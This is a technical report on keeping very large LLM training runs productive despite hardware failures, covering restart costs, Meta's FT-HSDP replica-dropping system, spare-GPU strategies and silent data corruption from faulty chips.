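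*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) explains why starting a run takes longer with more GPUs. In Nvidia's standard communication library, every GPU's process has to contact the same central process before training starts. That process handles the requests one after another, so at 100,000 GPUs the last one waits 100 seconds to connect. Above about 64,000 GPUs, the queue of requests overflowed and the system silently dropped some of them. The library also maps the network with an algorithm whose running time quadruples when the number of GPUs doubles.

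Meta's engineers replaced the central process with a shared directory, rewrote the slowest algorithms and reduced the number of times the GPUs exchange setup data. Si and colleagues report that setup at 96,000 GPUs took more than four minutes with the standard library, and that Meta's version is up to 11 times faster. This seems to conflict with the 200 seconds measured by Salpekar and colleagues, who also used a Meta version of the library. The likely reason is that the 11-fold gain applies to creating a single group of all the GPUs, while a training job needs about ten groups. The two teams may also have used different versions.

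ByteDance had earlier made a larger improvement on a smaller cluster. According to *MegaScale* (2024), connection setup on 2,048 GPUs originally took 1,047 seconds because processes kept waiting for every other process in the job. Engineers removed most of these waits and reduced the time to under five seconds. On more than 10,000 GPUs, setup took under 30 seconds.

### The 44% estimate

Salpekar and colleagues calculated their 44% useful share from a ten-minute restart every 18 minutes and did not observe it over a long synchronous run. Like the simple formula, their calculation subtracts a full ten minutes for every failure. With random failures, the exact formula gives 57% before checkpoint overhead and 54% after it. At one failure every 30 minutes, which is closer to the recent rate on Prometheus, the useful share is the 68% in the table.

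Any of these figures would be a sharp drop from Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, which spent 95% to 97% of its time training. That job was interrupted about every 2.6 hours, so a loss of 3% to 5% means five to eight minutes per interruption, which fits the restart times Meta measured. The larger run does worse mainly because its failures are assumed to come almost nine times as often.

Even if only 44% of the run's time were productive, the final model would be only modestly worse. With *a* = 0.1, a run of fixed length would end with a removable loss about 9% higher than it would have without interruptions. The developer could make up the difference by training 2.3 times as long, but that would occupy 100,000 GPUs for months longer than planned.

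A run can also lose time after training resumes. Reflection AI recorded 103 recoveries in its pre-training run on 6,144 GPUs. The median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, but the run then took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases, it crashed again before it fully recovered. Reflection AI estimates the total at roughly an hour per restart, though the GPUs were doing useful work for much of that hour. The drop in average MFU from 21% to 18% suggests that the run lost about half an hour of full-speed training to each slow recovery.

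On 100,000 GPUs with a failure every half hour, a run that recovered this slowly would almost never reach full speed. The slow recovery may be specific to Reflection AI's system. In Meta's short test on 98,000 GPUs, throughput returned to normal after the failed replica rejoined.

### Why 300,000 GPUs is not a limit on scale

If restarts take ten minutes and there is one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a synchronous run gets the most done with about 300,000 GPUs. Each added GPU contributes computation, but when it fails, all the others have to stop. Beyond about 300,000, the extra stops waste more work than the added GPUs contribute. Tripling the cluster from 100,000 to 300,000 GPUs increases the work done by only about half, and a million GPUs would do less than half as much as 100,000.

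This size equals the GPU-hours per failure divided by the restart time, so it grows as failures become rarer or restarts get faster. Cutting restarts to one minute would raise it to three million GPUs. Reaching Meta's reliability goal of 100,000 GPU-hours per interruption, with ten-minute restarts, would raise it to 600,000.

Faster restarts alone would probably not be enough for a run on a million GPUs. With a failure about every three minutes, a synchronous run would have to restart within ten seconds, half the length of a normal training step, to lose no more than 5% of its time to restarts.

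The alternative is to restart only the replica where the failure occurred. A replica of 8,192 GPUs has a failure about every six hours, so with ten minutes of downtime per failure, it would lose less than 3% of its time, no matter how many other replicas were in the run. Meta estimates that this kind of design would raise effective training time at 100,000 GPUs from 44% to 80%, with most of the remaining loss coming from short stalls that still affect every replica.

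## How do giant runs keep training through failures?

Engineers can shorten restarts by keeping spare machines ready and holding checkpoints in memory, and they can avoid some restarts by using networks that route around broken links. These measures may not be enough at 100,000 GPUs, so Meta has built a system that drops a broken replica and keeps training with the others.

### Standby machines

A warm standby is a machine that has already started its software and is waiting to replace one that fails. In ByteDance's management system, ByteRobust, standbys test their own hardware before they join a run, so a restart is less likely to bring in another bad machine. Wan and colleagues report that standbys made recovery up to 10.9 times faster in tests on 16,384 GPUs.

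Owners can run small jobs on idle standby machines. *ReCycle* (2024), a paper on training with missing machines, warns that evicting those jobs takes time and can stall the large run. With a failure every half hour on 100,000 GPUs, one extra minute per restart wastes about 3% of the whole cluster's time, which is probably more computing time than a small pool of standbys could give the small jobs.

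Prometheus keeps eight of the 72 GPUs in each group idle as hot spares, ready to take over at once. A spare in another rack could not replace a single failed GPU in the same way because it would be outside the fast group. ServerNews notes that a failure still interrupts the run, but recovery takes much less time.

Software has to find the faulty machine before a standby can replace it, and finding it can take longer than replacing it. At ByteDance, it took about a minute to detect a failure with a clear error message and another 2 to 15 minutes to find the machine responsible. One hang took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose. ByteRobust therefore sometimes removes a whole group of suspicious machines instead of looking for the exact one. It chooses the group by comparing what the programs on different machines were doing when the run stopped. This takes some healthy machines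 out of service but gets the run going again sooner.

Meta's diagnostic tool works out which GPUs are waiting for which. If A is waiting for B and B is waiting for C, but C isn't waiting for another GPU, C is probably at fault. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs of hundreds of GPUs, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Each analysis takes less than five seconds, even for jobs on 32,000 GPUs or more.

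ByteDance also holds routine code changes until the next failure and applies them during the restart, which avoids a planned interruption. If the new code is faulty, ByteRobust can go back to the old version.

With these methods, a ByteDance job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training over three months. But a cluster of that size is a much easier case. At one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, the job would stop about every five hours, and a 3% loss would be about nine minutes per stop. A job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour, so losing nine minutes each time would take up about 30% of the run.

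### Checkpoints in other machines' memory

After a failure, the replacement machine needs a copy of the model's state, and fetching it from remote storage can be slow. ByteRobust avoids this by keeping backup copies on other machines in the run. It stores each machine's backup outside the group of machines that it might remove together, so the backup survives even if the whole group is removed. This lets ByteDance save a checkpoint after every step with less than 0.9% overhead. An earlier system called GEMINI (unrelated to Google's models) also kept snapshots in memory for fast recovery.

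On 100,000 GPUs with 20-second steps, a run that saved every step would repeat only about ten seconds of work per failure. If the overhead stayed as low at that size and failures came every half hour, checkpoints and repeated work would take up about 1.5% of the time, down from 5.3% in the earlier calculation for saves to storage. Ten-minute restarts would still take up far more time.

A run still needs copies in permanent storage in case the whole cluster loses power. In Meta's system, only one replica needs to save the weights and optimizer state, but the system also records every replica's position in the training data after each step.

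### Networks that route around broken links

If a transfer between two GPUs depends on a single network path, one broken cable can stop the run. OpenAI's Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) uses many paths for each connection, so traffic can move away from a failed link while training continues.

Such a network can't route around a broken GPU, and Meta's failure counts suggest it would prevent few interruptions. Switches and cables caused only 8% of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run and 5% in the later job on 32,000 GPUs. Removing 8% of interruptions would lengthen a 30-minute gap between them to only about 33 minutes. The benefit could be larger if the network also caused many of the communication timeouts, or if a run depended on long links between buildings.

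### How Meta trains on without a broken replica

Meta calls its system Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism, or FT-HSDP. If one of 12 replicas breaks, the other 11 still have complete copies of the model and can continue, and the run loses a twelfth of its capacity until the broken one returns. The system handles a failure in these steps:

1. **Detecting the failure.** A GPU that is waiting for gradients from another replica gives up after 60 seconds, about three times the length of a normal step.
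2. **Checking the current step.** In each surviving replica, one GPU acts as leader and asks the others whether they finished exchanging gradients. If they all did, the replica updates its weights. Otherwise its GPUs discard their gradients and repeat the step.
3. **Dropping the broken replica.** The leaders use a shared service to agree on which replicas are healthy. The healthy ones form new connections and exchange gradients among themselves.
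4. **Rebuilding the broken replica.** The system replaces the failed GPU and restarts that replica while the others keep training.
5. **Copying the current state.** The rebuilt replica copies the latest weights and optimizer records directly from healthy replicas.
6. **Rejoining.** The rebuilt replica contributes a gradient of zero to its first step, and from the next step it trains normally.

The second step is necessary because a failure can interrupt the exchange halfway. One surviving replica may have all its gradients while another is still missing some. The first can then go on to step 100 while the second is still at step 99. FT-HSDP allows this, and the replica that is behind catches up the same way a rebuilt one does.

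The zero gradient solves a timing problem. While a rebuilt replica copies the model, the others are already training the next step, so the copy would normally be out of date when it arrived. Suppose that three healthy replicas are training step 100 and a fourth last worked at step 96. The fourth copies the state from the end of step 99. The healthy replicas compute gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃, and the fourth sends zero, so all four receive the same total:

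g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + 0

All four replicas then apply the same update to the same weights, so they finish step 100 with identical models. The fourth does not have to repeat steps 96 to 99. The other three wait only if copying takes longer than a step, so thousands of GPUs have to fetch their state within tens of seconds. To do this, they spread their requests over the healthy replicas and use a separate network from the one that carries training traffic.

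Nvidia's standard communication library couldn't support this design because the library requires a fixed list of members and has the GPUs control the exchange. GPUs are good at moving data but poorly suited to handling different kinds of errors. Meta wrote its own all-reduce, in which ordinary processors manage the connections and GPUs move the data. In a test with 16 GPUs exchanging 256-megabyte messages, it reached 41.3 gigabytes a second, compared with 41.2 for Nvidia's.

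Meta also had to speed up agreement between leaders. Its emulator showed that agreement would take nine seconds with 100,000 GPUs, nearly half a training step. Engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds before the cluster was ready, and agreement later took the same time on the real GPUs.

If a cluster were split into 100 replicas instead of 12, losing one would remove only 1% of its capacity. But each replica has to hold the whole model, so with fewer GPUs per replica, each GPU has to store more. Meta moves some of the optimizer's data to CPU memory to make room, and still uses only 10 to 20 replicas.

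### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Meta has tested FT-HSDP only once at full scale. In that test, Meta divided about 98,000 H100s in four buildings into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs and trained a model with several trillion parameters on text and images. Before a failure occurred, each GPU did about 450 trillion operations a second, the same as without the fault-tolerance system.

The engineers then killed one replica. Training stopped for about three minutes, twice as long as they had expected from a 60-second timeout and a repeated step. They traced 45 seconds of the delay to equipment that prevents sudden changes in power use, and another 45 seconds to a bug. The 11 remaining replicas then trained at their normal speed per GPU. When the twelfth rejoined, one step took about two minutes instead of 20 seconds, then the whole cluster returned to full speed.

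Salpekar and colleagues used these results to estimate effective training time with a failure every 18 minutes. They assumed that the cluster would stop completely for three minutes after each failure, run with 11 of 12 replicas for seven minutes and use all 12 for the other eight:

effective training time = (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The paper prints 11/18, which would give 68%. This looks like a misprint for 11/12, the share of replicas still working, which gives the stated 80%.

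The three-minute stop is a more serious problem. In the test, the cluster lost about 4 minutes and 40 seconds in total, about three minutes when the replica failed and another 100 seconds when it rejoined. With that total, the formula gives 72%. Meta has found ways to remove both 45-second delays, which would bring the total close to three minutes, but it had not repeated the test with those changes. The 80% figure therefore seems to depend on both fixes working.

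The gain over synchronous training is also smaller than the comparison with 44% suggests, because with random failures the synchronous figure is 57% before checkpoint overhead. Under the same assumption, an FT-HSDP cluster is outside a three-minute stop for e^(−3/18), or 85%, of the time. Each replica fails about every 216 minutes and misses another seven minutes of training, so it is available for e^(−7/216), or 97%, of the remaining time. Multiplying these gives 82%, so FT-HSDP would do about 1.4 times as much useful work as synchronous training, rather than the 1.8 times implied by the published figures.

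With a failure every half hour, the same calculation gives about 89%. On a million GPUs, with a failure about every three minutes, it gives only 36%, because every failure still stops the whole cluster for three minutes. Meta plans to connect FT-HSDP to its faster diagnostic tool, which could replace the 60-second timeout. A million-GPU run would probably need both this change and a much faster way for replicas to rejoin.

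### Does training with fewer replicas harm the model?

When a replica is missing, each step uses less data, so the gradient is a slightly noisier estimate of the best direction. With 11 of 12 replicas, the noise rises by about 4%, which seems too small to do much harm. The missing data isn't lost for good, because a rebuilt replica resumes its own share where it stopped, and the run trains on every batch exactly once.

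Meta could not practically train a full-size model twice to compare the results, so it used 256 H100s to train small mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Each had 16 experts and three billion active parameters, and the training data contained 500 billion tokens. After the first 200 billion tokens, the engineers began killing replicas. They varied the number of failures, how long each lasted, how many replicas were missing at once and the numerical precision.

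In the harshest setting, three replicas were missing at once during two periods of 4,000 steps each, in a run of 11,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more than usual during the failures but returned to the level of an uninterrupted run. By the end, results on coding, reasoning, math and general text also showed no clear difference. Lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, reduced the fluctuations. The best rule multiplied the rate by the square root of the share of healthy replicas, so losing one of 12 would lower it by about 4%.

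These tests are good evidence that a smaller batch does little damage in itself, but it is less clear that they represent a giant run. The full-scale model was dense, meaning that it used all its parameters for every token, and it was vastly larger. The failures would also follow a different pattern. With a failure every 18 minutes, 11,000 steps would include about 200 failures, each removing a replica for about 30 steps, instead of two very long ones. Meta also tested shorter failures, but tests on small models cannot detect problems that appear only at full size.

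Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolation is questionable. They defend it by arguing that almost no company can afford repeated experiments at full scale, and that developers routinely choose training settings based on small experiments. The full-scale test went as expected, but it was too short to show much about the quality of a finished model.

### Google's elastic training, ReCycle and SPARe

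Google already used a similar approach for a production model, Gemini 2.5. According to its 2025 report on the model, which Salpekar and colleagues quote, the system "automatically continues training with fewer slices of TPU chips" after a local failure. A slice is a set of TPUs with fast connections between them. As in Meta's design, the run loses some capacity but does not make all the healthy chips wait for a replacement.

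*ReCycle* sets a useful target for any such system: training should continue at 99% of its normal speed or better if 1% of the servers fail. When machines fail, the software rebuilds the pipelines of model layers, so it can keep using healthy machines that FT-HSDP would take offline with the rest of their replica. But Salpekar and colleagues argue that rebuilt pipelines could work poorly if they crossed the slow links between buildings, and that standard communication software would still take a long time to reconnect the machines.

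*SPARe* proposes a way to keep the batch complete when replicas are missing. The system divides each batch into parts and assigns every part to several replicas in advance. Ordinary replication of degree three triples the work because each replica computes three parts in every step. With SPARe, each replica has a list of parts but normally computes only the first. After a failure, the survivors compute more of their lists until they have covered every part, and the software reorders the lists to keep the number of rounds low. The total gradient is the same as it would have been without the failure.

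This protection doubles the computation time after a single failure. If one of 200 replicas fails, the other 199 have to compute 200 parts, so at least one must compute two while the others wait. With k of N replicas missing, the minimum number of rounds is N/(N − k), rounded up, which is two whether one replica is missing or half of them are. FT-HSDP would lose only 1/200 of its capacity after the first failure, because it continues with a smaller batch.

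In the paper's simulation of 600,000 H100s, with a failure every five minutes and a full restart that took an hour, training with SPARe took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as it would have without failures. That was 40% to 52% less time than ordinary replication needed, and a run that relied only on checkpoints barely advanced. The simulated system was running 87% to 97% of the time, but training was still slow because much of the work was redundant.

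An hour per restart is probably too pessimistic. In Meta's measurements, only the time to reconnect the GPUs grew clearly with the size of the cluster. If that part alone grew sixfold, from 200 seconds to 20 minutes, a restart on 600,000 GPUs would take less than half an hour. The simulation also favored SPARe by assuming that the surviving GPUs would detect a failure within seconds and regroup in a tenth of a second. Meta's system waits 60 seconds before it treats a GPU as failed.

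The simulation did not include a system that drops a replica and accepts a smaller batch. By the calculation used above for FT-HSDP, such a system would be productive about 54% of the time with a three-minute stop every five minutes. That is better than SPARe's result, even though the calculation assumes much slower recovery. Dropping the replica looks like the better choice unless small changes in batch size turn out to harm large models.

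### Muse Wonder's goodput and the cost of idle spares

Lee and colleagues report goodput above 85% for the pre-training runs of Muse Wonder and above 90% for its reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. These figures come from production runs, so they are stronger evidence than the 80% estimate from one short test. Goodput may be higher in reinforcement learning because many machines can generate attempts independently, so if one fails, the others don't always have to stop.

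The pre-training result fits what FT-HSDP should achieve. According to ServerNews, Prometheus can confine a fault to one replica while the others repeat the step and continue. At Muse Wonder's interruption rate, Meta's formula would give 87% for a run on 100,000 GPUs. But a run on 50,000 GPUs could also reach 85% with ordinary restarts of about eight minutes. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that FT-HSDP works as well in production as Meta estimated.

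Goodput can overstate how much of the whole cluster's time goes into training. If the 85% covers only the GPUs assigned to the run, it leaves out the idle spares. With 64 of every 72 GPUs working, training would use 85% × 64/72, or about 76%, of all GPU time. At the planned size of one million GPUs, Meta would have about 111,000 hot spares, which is more GPUs than it used for the entire FT-HSDP test.

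Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, explain why Meta accepts this. They modeled a cluster of 73,728 GPUs in 1,024 racks, each with 36 trays of two GPUs. In the model, a tray fails on average once in 20,000 hours, a whole rack once in 10,000 hours, and repairs take a day. If racks have no spare trays, about 4.6% of them would be out of service on average, and the cluster would need to keep 8.6% in reserve to cover days when more are out. With four spare trays in every rack, the rack can keep working while most broken trays wait for repair, so a reserve of 1.4% is enough.

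The table compares this layout with others that divide the GPUs into smaller groups. The last column gives the model's estimate of the cluster's useful output, in equivalent GPUs, after accounting for failures, idle spares and differences in speed.

| GPUs in each group | Hot spares in each group | Whole groups in reserve | Effective training time | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | none | 8.6% | 68.8% | 59,821 |
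| 72 | 8 | 1.4% | 68.5% | 61,134 |
| 36 | none | 4.7% | 68.0% | 56,110 |
| 18 | none | 2.6% | 66.4% | 49,912 |

Effective training time is low here partly because Quirk and colleagues count idle spares as lost time, so these percentages are not comparable with Muse Wonder's 85%. Excluding the idle GPUs raises the figure for the layout with eight hot spares from 68.5% to about 78%.

Smaller groups need fewer spares, but they do worse overall because language models train faster when more GPUs share the fastest connections. Among the 72-GPU layouts, hot spares increase output by only about 2%. They leave more GPUs idle than racks without hot spares do, but the working GPUs run 3.4% faster because they can use some of the power that the idle ones don't need. Quirk and colleagues find that without that extra speed, racks with no hot spares would produce slightly more at Meta's failure rates.

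The best number of spares also depends on how reliable the hardware becomes. The model's failure rates imply about 38,000 GPU-hours per interruption, while Prometheus now achieves more than 54,000. As failures become rarer or repairs faster, Meta may be able to use some of the GPUs it now keeps idle. A simulation agreed with the model to within 1%, but it used the same assumptions, so it confirms the calculations and not the failure rates. *AIReSim* (2026) presents another simulator for estimating how much spare capacity a cluster needs.

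## When does a fault damage the model without stopping the run?

A faulty chip can return a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Training continues, and the wrong number can corrupt the weights of every replica. In experiments, most of these faults did little lasting harm. A few ruined the model, and others made it slightly worse with no obvious sign in the loss.

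### How a chip returns a wrong number

GPU memory stores extra bits with the data, which lets the hardware detect or repair most flipped bits. The circuits that multiply and add have fewer checks. If a worn circuit is slightly slow, a signal can arrive after the chip has recorded the result, so the chip records a wrong bit. Whether this happens depends on the temperature, the voltage and the numbers in the calculation.

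Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a GPU of this kind at ByteDance in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. They repeated one matrix multiplication on it about 920,000 times. One value in the result should have been about −8.6 × 10^20, but the GPU occasionally returned nearly zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they trained a small model on the same GPU 50 times with identical settings, the loss went wrong in only one run.

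Testing before use misses many defects because they develop later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Tests before deployment had found only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of service. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the circuits. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked normal.

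A wrong number spreads when the replicas combine their gradients. Suppose 12 replicas should each contribute 0.05 to the gradient for one weight, for a total of 0.6. If a faulty GPU sends 1,000 instead, all-reduce gives every replica a total of 1,000.55, and they all make the same bad update. Their copies of the model still match, so comparing the copies would not reveal the error. Averaging over the 12 replicas divides any error by 12, but in this case the average would still be about 83 instead of 0.05.

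### How often it happens

Meta attributed six interruptions of the 54-day Llama 3 run to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google estimated that such corruption would affect Gemini training every week or two. Meta traced 37 interruptions of its 32,000-GPU job to seven servers, but that count includes interruptions caused by invalid numbers as well as by silent corruption. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance.

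| Training | Incidents | GPU-hours per incident | Gap at the same rate on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 6 | 3.5 million | 35 hours |
| Meta job on 32,000 GPUs | 37 | about 1.5 million | 15 hours |
| ByteDance | 18 | 1.9 million | 19 hours |

These rates are surprisingly close, given how differently the companies looked for errors. They suggest that a run on 100,000 GPUs would have roughly one known incident a day. At ByteDance, the rate fell as engineers removed bad machines, with 13 of the 18 incidents occurring in the first half of the period.

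Many more incidents could have gone undetected. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible training failure, such as a loss that was no longer a valid number. The company might have missed the other 15 without its detection software.

### Meta's 32 damaged parameters

During Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion once suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Parameters in a language model are usually much smaller than 1. All 32 were in a single expert in one layer of a mixture-of-experts model. Because each expert processes only some of the tokens, much of the text would have bypassed the damaged parameters, and the average loss might have changed very little. Salpekar and colleagues say that Meta detected silent corruption by evaluating the model.

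The engineers knew which server held each part of the model, so they could trace damaged parameters back to the faulty server. They also used diagnostic tools, probably because the location alone can match several servers. The matching GPU in each replica holds the same weights, and all-reduce would give them all the same bad update. Investigations of corrupted or invalid numbers on this job took from several hours to several days.

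### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the effects in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They trained models on 15 servers that a cloud provider had taken out of service for silent corruption, and paired each with a healthy server doing exactly the same calculations. Any two healthy servers gave bit-for-bit identical results, so every difference came from the faulty hardware.

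The researchers first measured the error in single steps, copying the correct weights back to the faulty server after each step. On the worst server, the error was at most 5.1% of the size of the gradient. On 12 of the 15 servers, it was always below 2%.

They then let the errors accumulate. During pre-training, the loss on every faulty server looked the same as on a healthy one, but the weights moved steadily away from the healthy server's. This drift is probably less harmful than it sounds, since its rate was similar on most servers, whether they made many errors or few. The errors seem to have pushed training onto a different path, as almost any tiny change would, and a different path can lead to an equally good model.

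Results from fine-tuning, a shorter stage that adapts a trained model to a task, mostly support this interpretation. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as those from healthy servers. The answers from these two groups of models differed no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently.

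But on one server, the model's loss spiked near the end of training on one set of questions, and the finished model got none of them right, compared with 91% for the model from the healthy server. Models on other servers had loss spikes earlier in training and recovered.

These runs lasted only a few thousand steps, and each used one server for all its calculations. In a very large run, a faulty server contributes a tiny share of each gradient, so its small errors should matter less. But the run also lasts far longer, so a rare, damaging error has more chances to occur. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used faulty production hardware, found that the effect of such errors depends strongly on how stable the training is.

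### LLM-PRISM's 7,664 training runs

Defective machines are scarce, so Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026) introduced permanent defects into a simulation of the H100's circuits and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch 7,664 times on 16 real H100s. In each run, software made one GPU produce errors that followed the recorded patterns and that the chip's own checks would have missed.

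The researchers judged the finished models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. They counted a model as unchanged if its perplexity was within 1% of normal, because healthy runs varied by up to 1%. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has 124 million parameters, in three number formats. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits per number, and FP8 uses eight.

| Number format | Unchanged | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
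|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because the models that finished varied least, although FP8 runs also crashed most often. This combination is good for avoiding hidden damage, because after a crash engineers know something is wrong and can go back to a checkpoint.

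Faults that caused errors in 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity. Those that caused errors in 5% or more damaged the model, and the damage was worse when the fault began early in training. Even with an error in every step, the median FP16 model had a perplexity of 28.58, against 28.54 without faults. However, the worst 5% of models had perplexities above 192, or a loss of about 5.3 instead of 3.4.

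Some models with nearly normal perplexity also did worse on tests of reading and pronoun use. Scores on these tests are noisy for such small models, so this is weaker evidence than the perplexity results. Still, it suggests that a normal loss curve can't rule out damage.

The harm also depended on where the error occurred. Errors in the weight gradients did little harm, while errors in the forward pass, or in the gradients passed backward between layers, caused many crashes. Tyagi and colleagues attribute this partly to the averaging of weight gradients across GPUs, but that can't fully explain it, because an error in the forward pass also reaches the other GPUs only through averaged gradients. The bigger reason may be that an error earlier in the computation alters many gradients at once.

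*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors in queries and keys are especially hard to notice. A language model's attention calculation compares these numbers to decide how much each earlier token matters. In tests on two small models, corrupting them barely moved the loss at first but left it higher in the end than most other errors did. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused larger jumps in the loss that faded.

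This is probably because attention converts the comparison scores into fractions that add up to one. Even a badly wrong score then produces normal-looking numbers, but the model learns from the wrong tokens. An alarm triggered only by jumps in the loss could therefore miss some of the most harmful errors.

### Finding the chip by repeating the calculation

Deterministic replay repeats part of a run in exactly the same way. If two healthy groups of GPUs start from the same checkpoint, use the same data and do every operation in the same order, their results will match to the last bit. A mismatch means one group has a faulty chip.

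The order of addition matters because computers round their results. In the usual four-byte format, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and communication software may change the order when a network link fails. Engineers have to set the order in advance for both, or harmless rounding differences will look like corruption.

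ByteDance's replay system, SDCHunter, starts when engineers see a suspicious event such as a loss spike. It works in two stages:

1. **Finding the group.** The system splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares short fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. This takes fewer than 100 steps. Engineers remove the suspicious group, and training resumes within an hour.
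2. **Finding the GPU.** Away from the main run, the system repeats the faulty step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one. It compares the results layer by layer until it finds the first wrong value and the GPU that produced it.

Zheng and colleagues report that fixing the order of operations changed ByteDance's training speed by less than 0.01%, and that taking fingerprints added less than 4% overhead in tests on up to 512 GPUs. Checking every operation would have added 684%, so the system does so only for the small group in the second stage.

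A replay still occupies the whole cluster. At Meta's pace of 20 seconds per step, replaying 100 steps takes 33 minutes. With one replay a day, a run would lose about 2.3% of its time, plus the time spent on restarts.

Replay works poorly for very rare faults. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs made an error in only one replay out of 100 million, so a replay of 100 steps would almost certainly miss them. Zheng and colleagues say that SDCHunter found every confirmed defective GPU, but this leaves out any that nobody has confirmed. It detected 91% of the artificial errors they inserted. They estimate that if a fault visibly affects one step in 10,000, finding it with an older replay method could take 2.9 times as much computing as the entire training run.

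Meta's version of deterministic replay trains repeatedly on a single server and compares the checkpoints. To make the results repeatable, it turns off some of the fast attention code. The test is simple, but it could miss a fault that appears only when that code runs. Google also used the method for Gemini, but has not published how its system works.

A company can avoid waiting for a suspicious event by checking results during training. ByteDance's detection software, AEGIS, takes advantage of work that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two versions. It also checks some matrix multiplications with the rule

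(A × B) × **1** = A × (B × **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. Both sides give the sum of each row of the answer, but the right side takes much less work. In production, Lei and colleagues kept the slowdown to 0.86% by checking only a sample of the multiplications. On eight machines with known faults, AEGIS detected all eight, while the vendor's tests detected two. ByteDance had already screened these machines before putting them into service, so they were unusually hard cases for the vendor's tests.

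Xia and colleagues propose calculating queries and keys twice and using lighter checks elsewhere. This slowed two models of about one billion parameters or fewer by 1.65% and 6.76%. It should work well for faults that come and go, but both calculations run on the same chip, so it would miss a defect that gives the same wrong answer twice. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) studies errors in GPU matrix multiplications and proposes watching for updates of unusual size. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, that method added 11% to 12% overhead and prevented only about 40% of the damage from small errors.

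### OpenAI's torch.sum bug

Software bugs can cause the same symptoms as faulty chips. In a recorded 2025 conversation about training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers described several unexplained problems they had during the run, with different symptoms. One was a crash that happened only once every hundred or every thousand steps. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, called it "something very easy to dismiss".

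The possible causes included faulty hardware, corrupted data and mistakes in OpenAI's own code, and the team did not know whether it had one bug or several. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes.

The cause was a bug in torch.sum, the function that adds up numbers in the widely used PyTorch library. OpenAI had written most of its GPU code itself and used PyTorch only for minor operations. On certain unusual data, torch.sum took a rarely used code path that calculated the wrong memory address. When an engineer fixed the bug, all the remaining problems disappeared. It had been present from early in the run until the run was about 40% complete.

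In a run this large, a rare crash is easy to mistake for a hardware failure. If GPT-4.5's steps took 20 seconds, as Meta's do, a crash every hundred steps would come about every 33 minutes, which is close to the normal interruption rate for 100,000 GPUs.

It is unclear whether the bug harmed GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has not published a comparison of training with and without it. Crashes delay training, but going back to a checkpoint removes the work from the failed step. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes "silent correctness failures", which would mean that some steps continued with wrong results. The final 60% of the run used the corrected code, so the model had plenty of time to recover from small errors.

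ByteDance's engineers have made the opposite mistake and blamed software for errors caused by faulty hardware. In one case, a GPU miscounted the tokens assigned to different experts. The program crashed later because two blocks of data had different sizes, and the error message pointed to code that was correct. Zheng and colleagues say that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect a chip.

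Repeating a run can help distinguish hardware faults from software bugs. ByteDance started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. At least six had loss spikes, at different steps, while others had none. A software bug triggered by particular data would usually appear at the same step every time, so the engineers suspected hardware and found a defective GPU. The test isn't conclusive, because some software bugs also depend on timing or the contents of memory.

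### How much damage could a finished model carry?

Hidden damage is probably small in most giant runs, but no developer has published a direct test. Such a test would require training the same model twice, once with the corruption and once without.

Small experiments give a rough idea of how much harm these faults can do. Xia and colleagues corrupted ten values at a time on one of six GPUs in almost every step, which raised the final loss of a model with about one billion parameters by 0.017. If the removable part of a model's loss is 1.00 and *a* = 0.1, as in the earlier scaling example, making up that difference would take about 18% more compute. One bad GPU among 100,000 should do much less harm, because its errors carry much less weight in the average.

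The experiments also can't detect small drops in model quality. LLM-PRISM counts a model as unchanged even if its loss is 0.01 too high. Under the same assumptions, that difference is equivalent to losing about a tenth of the training compute, which would cost a lot of money in a very large run.

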